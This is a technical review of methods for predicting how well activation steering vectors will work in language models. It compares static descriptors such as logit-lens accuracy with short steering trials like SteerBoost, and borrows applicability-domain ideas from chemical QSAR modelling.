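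After van Tilborg and colleagues' *Correction* (2023) fixed a bug in the labelling of cliffs, 9% to 54% of molecules belonged to a cliff, depending on the data set. Models tended to make larger errors on these molecules. For the method that performed best on average, the extra error was only 0.080 log units, a factor of about 1.2 in potency, but it reached 0.32 log units, a factor of about 2.1, in one data set. These figures compare cliff molecules with all molecules, including those in cliffs, so they understate the gap between cliff molecules and the rest. Cliff molecules in the test set usually had close relatives in the training set, so a distance-based domain would have accepted most of them.

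### Do steering vectors have cliffs?

Under the first-order approximation, cliffs, where similar vectors have very different effects, seem possible mainly for vectors with weak effects. If the steering vectors and the gradient of the behaviour's score all have length 1, a vector's effect per unit of strength is the cosine of its angle to the gradient. Two vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.98 are 11.5 degrees apart. If one lies 20 degrees from the gradient, its effect is 0.94 and the other's is between 0.85 and 0.99. If it lies 85 degrees away, its effect is 0.09 and the other's is between −0.11 and 0.28. The extremes occur only when the small difference between the vectors points along the gradient, which is unlikely by chance in thousands of dimensions.

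Azizi and colleagues came close to producing such pairs deliberately. They changed the directions of their vectors only slightly, and this improved longer answers. But improving a vector that already works is a smaller change than a tenfold difference in potency.

Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues (2025), in *To Steer or Not to Steer?*, report a more dramatic case. They tried to make models more accurate, using difference-of-means vectors between the examples on which a model erred most and least. For a spam-recognition task, they built vectors for a small Llama model from the 50, 100 and 200 most extreme examples of each kind. Steering with these vectors removed 84%, 6% and 0% of the model's original errors, respectively.

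Each larger set contains the smaller ones, so the vectors may well be similar, but the researchers don't report their cosine similarities. Adding less extreme examples probably also shortens the vector, which reduces its effect at a fixed steering strength. Measuring accuracy could also create a cliff by itself, because accuracy depends only on which label has the higher probability. If many answers are close to a tie, a slightly stronger steering effect can flip them all at once. One could test this by steering with mixtures of the vectors and tracking the probabilities as well as the accuracy. Chemists can't run an equivalent test because there is no molecule halfway between two others.

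Some apparent cliffs come from a missing descriptor. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, "solid or liquid" and "even or odd" have similar peak lens accuracies (0.210 and 0.265), but steering raised the target word's probability by 0.146 for the first and 0.006 for the second. The "solid or liquid" vector is about eight times as long, and the output layer ranks its target word first but ranks "odd" in the thousands. Adding either vector length or target-word rank as a second descriptor would separate the two concepts.

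Dissimilar vectors can also have similar effects, as Venkatesh and Kurapath's did on traits such as formality, though those effects may have been small. A domain based on the distance between vectors could therefore exclude a new vector whose effect is ordinary.

### Matched and mixed concepts

Billa's comparison of mixed and matched families is the clearest case of a steering predictor that seems to work only within limits. The rank correlation between peak lens accuracy and the steering effect was 0.18 across the mixed families, which have different formats, and 0.86 in Gemma-2-2B across the matched families, which share a two-answer design. Billa argues that lens accuracy was informative for the mixed families too, but that differences in the number of possible answers, target group size and prompt format hid the relation.

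The mixed families support this interpretation because their descriptor and endpoint measured different things. For geography, lens accuracy is averaged over questions about capitals, continents and languages, but the steering vector pushed towards only "Spanish", the correct answer to 56 of the 564 prompts. The lens could be accurate on most prompts in such a family and still fail on those whose answer is the steering target. In the matched families, each of the two answers is correct for about half the prompts.

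Another possible explanation is that the mixed set contained few concepts that steering barely affects. Among the matched families, a cluster near zero made a high correlation easier to achieve, and without it the correlation in Gemma was only 0.52. The five mixed families that Billa describes all peak at 0.28 or higher. The p-value for the mixed families, 0.54, implies about 14 cases rather than five, and with 14 cases the 95% interval around the mixed correlation of 0.18 runs from about −0.39 to 0.65. That interval includes 0.52, so the mixed result is compatible with the same moderate relation that holds among the steerable matched families.

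The published numbers allow a rough test of transfer. A straight line fitted to the 24 matched families in Gemma predicts a rise in probability of 0.002 + 0.290 × lens accuracy. The table gives this line's predictions for the five mixed families. With one descriptor and 24 cases, the leverage limit is 3 × 2/24 = 0.25.

| Mixed family | Peak lens accuracy | Leverage | Predicted rise | Measured rise |
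|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | 0.280 | 0.07 | 0.084 | 0.084 |
| Analogies | 0.451 | 0.18 | 0.133 | 0.149 |
| Word changes | 0.512 | 0.24 | 0.151 | 0.244 |
| Arithmetic | 0.686 | 0.49 | 0.201 | 0.130 |
| Sequences | 0.711 | 0.53 | 0.208 | 0.350 |

The typical error is 0.083, nearly twice the 0.044 for matched families left out of the fit. Arithmetic and sequences exceed the leverage limit, and sequences have the largest error. Word changes lie just inside the limit, but the prediction for them is still off by 0.093. Leverage could not have revealed a difference in format because no descriptor records the format. Five families are too few for a firm conclusion, and some of the measured effects differ between the paper's tables, such as geography's, which is 0.084 in one and 0.240 in another.

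Chemists likewise do not expect a Hansch equation to work for molecules with a different core from those it was fitted to. *A Review of Quantitative Structure–Activity Relationship (QSAR) Models* describes two models of thyroid disruption built from 22 polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs) and used only to predict other PCBs. Their builders did not state a domain of applicability, and neither did the builders of about 37% of the models in the review. Billa's matched families are like this series of related molecules. Unlike a chemist, a steering researcher can rewrite a new concept's prompts to fit the series, but the forecast then applies to the rewritten prompts, which may not be the ones where she wants to steer.

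The steering effect itself can be quite stable within a narrow series. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026), one intervention raised the number of questions a model declined to answer from 132 to 316 out of 400. The increase ranged from 42 percentage points for questions about songs to 52 for questions about films.

### Other layers and other models

Because lens accuracy stays at zero until late in each model, it can't rank the middle layers, where many studies of behaviour steer.

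Rankings of steering effects carry over to another model better than the sizes of those effects. Lens accuracy measured in one model predicted the ranking of steering effects in another, with correlations of 0.64 to 0.88, although Duan found that the best SAE descriptor changed from model to model. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared the transfer of probes that detect questions a model cannot answer with the transfer of steering vectors that make it decline to answer them. A transferred probe kept 89% to 96% of the above-chance accuracy of the second model's own probe, while a transferred difference-of-means vector achieved only 30% to 79% of the effect of that model's own vector. Successful detection in a new model is therefore weak evidence that steering will work equally well there.

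A predictor's reliability may also depend on model size. Billa found that the correlation between lens accuracy and steering across five Pythia models rose from 0.42 in the smallest (160 million parameters) to 0.86 in the two largest (2.8 and 6.9 billion). The number of families with a lens accuracy above 0.1 also rose, from five to nine of 23, so there was more variation to predict in the larger models.

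The best evidence from a much more capable model comes from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading model of 2025. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) built vectors for 171 emotions from short stories the model wrote. They asked the model to choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities, from formatting data to helping with fraud, and converted its choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. For each emotion, they correlated how active its vector was on each activity's description with that activity's score. This correlation is a static descriptor because it can be computed without steering the model.

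They then steered with 35 of the vectors on half of the activities and measured the change in Elo score. The "blissful" vector, whose activity correlated with preference at 0.71, raised the scores by 212 points on average. The "hostile" vector, which correlated at −0.74, lowered them by 303. Across the 35 vectors, the descriptor correlated with the steering effect at 0.85. They set the steering strength relative to the typical length of the model's activations, which should keep differences in vector length from producing this result.

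The 0.85 correlation comes from a narrow set of concepts, all of them emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues chose the 35 emotions to cover both positive and negative correlations, and a wide spread makes a high correlation easier to obtain. Many of the emotions are also near-synonyms or opposites, so a single contrast between pleasant and unpleasant could account for much of the correlation. The descriptor and the endpoint also use the same activities and A-or-B choices. The study shows that measurements from an unsteered model can predict the effects of steering in a large commercial model, but it doesn't show that the same descriptor would work for refusal or sycophancy.

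Larger models may also respond to steering in ways that smaller ones don't. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, steered Llama-3.3-70B off topic and found that it sometimes interrupted itself and returned to the question while the steering was still active. A forecast based on the first few words would miss this recovery. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a forum post about a small set of experiments, reports that the range of workable strengths was narrower in larger models. If that holds more widely, a strength calibrated on a small model could be too high for a large one.

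### Other steering methods and endpoints

A forecast for one steering method may not apply to another, even for the same task and model. On a set of yes-or-no questions, Hedström and colleagues found that steering with difference-of-means vectors hardly changed the accuracy of Qwen-2.5-3B, with scores between −0.01 and 0.02. Steering along the direction of a logistic probe scored 0.38. Someone who had correctly forecast a low score for difference-of-means steering would have been wrong to conclude that the task couldn't be steered.

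Changing only how researchers read the model's answer can reverse the result. The spam vector's score of 0.84 came from comparing the probabilities of the labels immediately after the prompt. When the researchers instead let the model write and took the first valid label in its text, the same vector scored −1.00, meaning accuracy fell to zero. A model that gave every message the same label would normally get some right, so steering may have stopped the model from producing a usable label. The gap between multiple-choice and free-text results for separation could have a similar cause. An endpoint such as "accuracy on spam" is therefore too vague unless it specifies how researchers read the answer.

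### Declining to steer

Hedström's group also developed a method that leaves the model alone when success is doubtful. They train a linear probe, with weights w, to predict the model's error from an activation h. If the prediction w·h is at or below a threshold τ, they don't steer. Otherwise they add the smallest vector that brings the predicted error down to τ:

v = ((τ − w·h) / ‖w‖²) w

To choose τ, they steer the model on labelled calibration examples with each of ten candidate thresholds. They keep only thresholds that raise accuracy by more than

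b = √(ln(2K/δ) / (2N))

where K is the number of candidates, N is the number of examples and δ is the accepted risk of a false improvement. With ten candidates, 500 examples and δ = 0.01, the gain must exceed 8.7 percentage points. If no threshold passes, they don't steer on that task at all.

This margin may be too small for the guarantee they derive from it. The formula assumes that each example's result varies over a range of 1, but the change in whether an answer is correct can be −1, 0 or 1. That is a range of 2, for which the same inequality requires a margin twice as wide.

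In practice, the method rarely lowered accuracy. Across the paper's 60 combinations of data set, model and way of reading the answer, difference-of-means vectors built from 100 extreme examples of each kind lowered accuracy in 25 when applied at a fixed strength. With the calibrated procedure, vectors of the same type raised accuracy in 15 and lowered it in none. The full method, which uses the error probe's direction, raised accuracy in 24, left it unchanged in 34 and lowered it very slightly in two.

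Such calibration requires steering the model on the task in question, so it measures the effect instead of predicting it. It also has its own applicability domain, because the guarantee depends on future prompts coming from the same distribution as the calibration examples. The guarantee would not cover a vector calibrated on English spam messages and then used on Spanish messages.

A probe can also decide, prompt by prompt, whether to steer. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, steering only on questions that a probe flagged preserved more of the desired abstentions than steering on every question at a strength that did the same harm elsewhere. The gains were 29 percentage points with the probe and 25 without it in Llama, 25 and 12 in Qwen, and 17 and 15 in Gemma. Even where steering can't correct errors, a probe may help decide which answers to withhold. Liu's probe for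 medical errors did this with an AUROC of 0.610, which is modest but better than five other measures of uncertainty.

### What a domain statement would contain

A domain statement for a steering predictor would need to cover the concepts, layers, models, steering methods and endpoints on which it has been tested. The table gives an example for the line fitted to Billa's matched families.

| Item | Example: lens accuracy in Gemma-2-2B |
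|---|---|
| Concept | Two one-token answers, about equally frequent, in short fixed templates |
| Descriptor range | Peak lens accuracy from 0 to about 0.5 |
| Layer | The best layer for each concept, found by steering at all of them |
| Model | Gemma-2-2B for the size of the effect; four other models, of up to 8 billion parameters, for rankings only |
| Steering method | Difference of means, added without rescaling |
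| Endpoint | Rise in the probability of the target word as the next token |
| Typical error | 0.044, against an average effect of 0.047 |
| Known exceptions | "Even or odd" and "plant or animal", which steer much less than predicted |

The layer entry matters in practice because the line predicts the effect at the best layer, and a user who hasn't searched for that layer can't count on that effect. For behaviours in free text, the statement would also need to give the range of steering strengths, the kinds of prompt and the judge that scores the answers.

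The boundary of a predictor's trusted range also needs testing, since Sahigara's group found that some boundaries excluded molecules the model predicted well. *Do Larger Models Really Win in Drug Discovery?* (Guo and Ding, 2026) tests models on randomly chosen molecules, then on molecules with unfamiliar cores, and then on whole regions of chemical space kept out of training. A steering study could leave out random concepts, then a whole topic, then a whole prompt format, and report the error at each step.

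## Does a short trial of steering predict better than static properties?

A researcher can predict the effects of steering by steering the model for a few tokens and looking at what happens inside it, instead of relying on static properties. Fan and colleagues ran the largest test of this method, and their predictor works moderately well even on new concepts. Few studies compare trials with static predictors on the same outcomes, and the results depend heavily on what the researchers measure during the trial.

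### The ASTEER dataset

Fan and colleagues combined 150 concepts with 50 prompts from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions. The concepts are split evenly among surface form (such as using emojis), discourse (such as asking a clarifying question), and persona, topic or framing (such as answering like a lawyer). They steered Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B with difference-of-means vectors at 45 strengths and probe vectors at 18. This produced about 1.4 million answers (150 × 50 × 63 × 3), a dataset they call ASTEER.

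A small OpenAI model, GPT-5-nano, labelled each answer as understeered, successful or oversteered. An understeered answer is coherent but lacks the concept, a successful one has the concept and still answers the prompt, and an oversteered one no longer answers the prompt coherently. On 600 answers, the model's labels agreed well with human annotators' labels (a Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers left out cases where the unsteered answer already showed the concept.

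Success rates ranged from 10.7% for probe vectors in Qwen to 23.2% for probe vectors in Gemma. Surface concepts had the lowest rates, at 7% to 15%. These rates average over all strengths, including many that were far too weak or too strong, so they don't mean that most concepts are hard to steer. The researchers also deliberately kept some concepts that seem almost impossible to steer, such as answering in exactly three bullet points.

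### How SteerBoost works

Fan's predictor, SteerBoost, compares a model's activations in two runs. The model first generates six tokens while steered. It then processes the same prompt and six tokens without steering, so any difference between the activations comes from the steering vector. SteerBoost compares the activations at four of the six tokens and at seven depths, from the steered layer to 15 layers later.

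If h̃ is the steered activation and h the unsteered one, the main features are:

- cos(h̃, v), how closely the steered activation points along the steering vector
- ‖h̃ − h‖, how far steering has moved the activation
- cos(h̃, h), how much of the original direction remains
- cos(h̃ − h, v), how closely the change still follows the steering vector

Suppose v is (1, 0) and, a few layers after steering, h is (3, 1) and h̃ is (4, 3). The change, h̃ − h, is (1, 2). It has length 2.24, but its cosine similarity with v is only 0.45 because the intervening layers have turned much of it away from v's direction.

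Other features measure how these quantities change from token to token, and two more are the vector's length and the steering strength. A classifier made of many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones, then predicts one of the three labels. Fan and colleagues trained it on 120 concepts and kept 30 others for testing. They also held out some prompts for the 120 training concepts.

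They report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three labels. For each label, F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of predictions of that label that are correct) and recall (the share of answers with that label that the classifier finds). A classifier that always predicts the same label scores at most one third.

For difference-of-means vectors, macro-F1 was about 0.80 on known concepts. The researchers reported about 0.72 on unseen ones, though their detailed results range from 0.69 to 0.72. Probe vectors were harder to predict, with scores of 0.68 to 0.74 on known concepts and 0.65 to 0.69 on unseen ones. The classifier recognised 87% to 93% of oversteered answers but misclassified 20% to 37% of successful answers as understeered, so a user who trusted it completely would reject many strengths that work.

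With difference-of-means vectors, the first two tokens accounted for more than 75% of the features' total importance, measured by how much each feature improved the trees. The two cosines with v mattered most, so the direction of the change was more informative than its size. In Qwen, a classifier trained on one kind of vector kept some of its accuracy on the other kind when its inputs excluded vector length and strength.

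### How much the trial adds

Vector length and steering strength are known before steering, so a classifier that uses only these two numbers is a static baseline. The table compares its macro-F1 with those of the full classifier and a classifier that uses only the four geometric features listed above.

| Model and vector | Known concepts, all features | Known, length and strength | Unseen concepts, all features | Unseen, geometry | Unseen, length and strength |
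|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, difference of means | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Gemma, difference of means | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| Llama, difference of means | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Qwen, probe | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Gemma, probe | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Llama, probe | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.58 |

On unseen concepts, the full classifier beat the static baseline by 0.08 to 0.17. The baseline did much better on known concepts than on unseen ones, and for probe vectors in Llama it beat the full classifier. This is probably because each concept has its own vector, so the trees can identify the concept from the vector's length and memorise which strengths worked for it. Memorising these strengths doesn't help with a new concept, just as a Free-Wilson model can't predict the effect of a substituent missing from its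 data.

The static baseline is weak because it includes no measure of separation, alignment or logit-lens accuracy. The results show that a trial predicts better than vector length and strength, but not whether it predicts better than the best static descriptors.

Some of the trial features are nearly static. At the steered layer, h̃ − h is αv, so the distance between the steered and unsteered activations is the strength times the vector's length. The cosine between h̃ and v at that layer depends only on the vector, the strength and the unsteered activation. Training a classifier on the steered layer alone would show how much the response of later layers adds to the prediction.

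Fan and colleagues also tested a simpler trial, in which a linear classifier takes a single steered activation as input. With the best choice of token and layer, the classifier was about as accurate as SteerBoost on known concepts. But it lost 9 to 13 points on unseen ones, which suggests that comparing steered and unsteered activations helps a predictor generalise.

### Entropy and divergence

Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Steering Effectiveness in Large Language Models*, predict steering quality from the model's token probabilities. Their normalised branching factor measures the effective number of continuations the model is choosing between. At each step, they compute the entropy H of the probabilities of the most likely next tokens and take exp(H), which they then average over the steps. exp(H) is 4 if four tokens are equally likely and 1 if one token is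 certain. They expect good steering to keep the average from falling sharply.

A high branching factor can also mean that the model has become confused, so they add a measure of whether the probabilities move towards the target concept. They apply the logit lens to the activation before steering, the activation after steering, and the steering vector alone, which gives three distributions p, p̂ and q. They then compute

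difference = KL(p ‖ q) − KL(p̂ ‖ q)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero for identical distributions and grows as they diverge. Suppose there are only two tokens, with p = (0.9, 0.1), p̂ = (0.5, 0.5) and q = (0.2, 0.8). The divergence from q falls from 1.15 to 0.22, so the difference is 0.92. A positive value means that steering has moved the model's vocabulary towards the vector's own.

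Two example runs steered Gemma-2-9B towards Christianity. Their branching factors were almost the same, but their quality scores were 0.22 and 0.11. Only the better run showed a clear shift in KL divergence. The researchers chose this pair to illustrate their point, so it is not evidence of how often the measure works.

The main test steered two Gemma-2 models towards nine concepts, such as anger, London and weddings, starting from the words "I think". Two language models each rated every 30-token text for the concept and for coherence, and multiplying a judge's two ratings gave its score. A regression on steering strength, branching factor and KL divergence predicted these scores with an R² of 0.47 for one judge and 0.54 for the other. Its typical error was 27% and 33% lower, respectively, than if it had always guessed the average.

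Jafari and colleagues don't report separate results for the two signals, so we can't tell how well each one tracks success, or how much of the prediction comes from steering strength alone. They made sure no experiment appeared in both the training and test data, but don't describe holding out whole concepts. If the split put London at strength 100 in the training data and London at 120 in the test data, the test would be fairly easy.

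They conclude that internal signals can predict steering quality before the text is complete. However, they calculated the signals over the whole 30-token text. Their method could replace the judge, but this experiment doesn't show that it could shorten the steering run.

### Comparisons on the same outcome

SteerBoost's macro-F1 values of 0.7 and lens accuracy's rank correlations of about 0.9 do not show which method predicts better, because the methods predict different things. SteerBoost predicts the label of a single answer at a given strength, while lens accuracy predicts which concepts have the largest effect at their best layer. Much of the variation in SteerBoost's labels comes from strengths that are obviously too low or too high.

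Khan and colleagues compared a trial with static descriptors as predictors of the required steering strength, for 89 features of their larger Gemma SAE. For each feature, they ran the model once with steering at strength 1 and used the resulting change in refusal rate as the predictor. Its rank correlation with the required strength was −0.339, compared with −0.435 for neighbour density and −0.404 for maximum cosine. With 89 features, a gap of 0.1 could easily be due to chance.

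This trial was also poor because half the features needed a strength of 3 or more to reach the refusal threshold, and small changes at strength 1 are hard to distinguish from noise. Khan and colleagues suggest that geometry provides information that low-strength trials do not. To show this, they would need to put both predictors in one regression and test whether geometry still improves the prediction.

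In a short trial, steered text is far more informative about side effects than activations are. Measured activation changes clearly improved on the propagation map of Ong and colleagues in only one of three models. Based on the reliability figures they report, side effects measured in text on half the prompts had rank correlations of 0.52 to 0.70 with those measured on the other half, while the map's correlations for new steering vectors were only 0.35 to 0.39.

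A much smaller trial might predict as well as the map. The Spearman–Brown formula, which relates a test's length to its reliability, suggests that 4 to 10 of the 96 prompts would be enough, or about 70 to 200 steered answers per vector. This estimate is rough because the formula treats the prompts as interchangeable, although they come from six different contexts.

Researchers usually calibrate steering in chat, but may then use it in an agent that calls tools over many turns. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) compares several predictors of how the strength needed for half the maximum effect (called the EC50 in pharmacology) changes between these settings. Llama-3.1-8B needed more strength as an agent than in chat, while three other models needed less.

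Lens accuracy predicted this shift worse than guessing the average did, though it wasn't designed for this purpose. Pinto's own predictor, which is computed without generating text, was almost perfect when tested by leaving out one of four model families at a time. It then predicted a shift in the wrong direction for a new model, Gemma-3-12B, which needed only 62% as much steering strength as an agent as it did in chat. Golbraikh and Tropsha warned about this failure. Pinto did not test SteerBoost, but the results suggest that a trial should use the setting where the vector will be deployed.

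With ASTEER, researchers could make a more direct comparison by computing alignment, the signal-to-noise ratio and other static descriptors from the texts behind each vector, then testing them against SteerBoost on the same 30 unseen concepts.

### What the forecasts cost

The table compares the reported savings.

| Forecast | Work required | Work it replaces | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|---|
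| Best layer, from the logit lens | One unsteered run per prompt, plus about 10% | Steering at each of 32 layers | About 30-fold |
| Best strength, from SteerBoost | Six steered tokens at each strength, plus up to 20 full answers | Full answers at all 45 strengths | 89% of generated tokens, while keeping 98% of the success rate |
| Side effects, from the propagation map | 1,288 to 2,039 unsteered answers per model | About 128,000 steered answers | 63- to 99-fold |

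For a given prompt and concept, SteerBoost ranks all 45 steering strengths by their predicted chance of success. The user then generates full answers in that order until a judge accepts one. Much of the token saving over a full search comes from stopping early, which doesn't require a predictor. Trying strengths from weakest to strongest and stopping at the first success succeeds in every case where the full search does, and uses about 28% as many tokens. SteerBoost reduces this to 11%.

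It also needs training data, which for difference-of-means vectors in one model means up to 120 × 30 × 45 = 162,000 steered answers. Compared with the early-stopping search, SteerBoost saves about seven answers for each combination of prompt and concept. Someone starting from nothing would therefore have to use it on about 22,000 combinations to save as many answers as the training required, unless a smaller training set worked nearly as well. Using an existing classifier avoids generating this data, but only for a model and type of vector it already covers.

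The logit lens needs no training, but the work it replaces already takes little compute when the outcome is a single word. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, the analysis of the controlled concept families took about two hours per model on one consumer graphics card. Fan and colleagues used 15 graphics cards for a day and a half for each combination of model and vector type. The lens would save much more compute if it could choose layers for free-text behaviours, but its value there is still unproven.

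For side effects, the amount of work the map saves also depends on the number of vectors. Measuring one vector fully takes 1,920 steered answers, and building the map takes about as many unsteered ones. The map would require fewer answers than the short trials estimated above only after somewhere between 6 and 28 vectors.

### When a static forecast still pays

Static forecasts are most useful when there are many candidates and few of them work. If a share s of candidates work, a researcher who tests them at random needs 1/s trials on average to find one that does. If screening raises the share from 5% to 12%, the expected number of trials falls from 20 to about 8. If it raises the share from 70% to 83%, the number falls only from 1.4 to 1.2, which hardly justifies computing the descriptor.

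An SAE can have too many features to test each one fully. Running Khan's full protocol on all 16,384 features of a small SAE would take 13 million completions, while neighbour density takes none. But a trial can be much shorter. The output score of Arad and colleagues takes one steered pass per feature on a three-word prompt, so it can be computed for the whole SAE. Wang and colleagues got steering scores 52.5% higher on average when they selected features by the change in the model's confidence, which also takes one steered pass, than when they selected them by output score. It therefore makes sense to generate full completions only for the best candidates, and to use weights to discard unlikely features only when even one pass per feature would take too much compute.

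Static forecasts are also useful for choosing a layer, because a search over strengths is wasted if the layer is wrong. Billa steered prompts about London towards Paris. At layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, where the logit lens could decode some of the answers, the model continued "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". Steering at the middle layer, a common default, had no effect. Layers with high lens accuracy also gave more effect for the same disturbance to unrelated prompts. For arithmetic, the ratio of effect to disturbance was 0.84 at the layer chosen using the lens and 0.094 at the middle layer. For behaviours without a one-word answer, the layer that worked for earlier behaviours is still the better starting point.

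Trials are a better way to choose the steering strength. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest finding the largest strength at which the output does not clearly degenerate, then searching only below it. Their theory narrows the search, but finding the upper limit and searching below it both require steering.

A team could use a static forecast of side effects, such as the propagation map, to choose behaviours and prompts for a short trial. The trial should also include refusal and any other behaviour whose failure would be serious, whatever the map predicts, because the map misses most of the largest effects.
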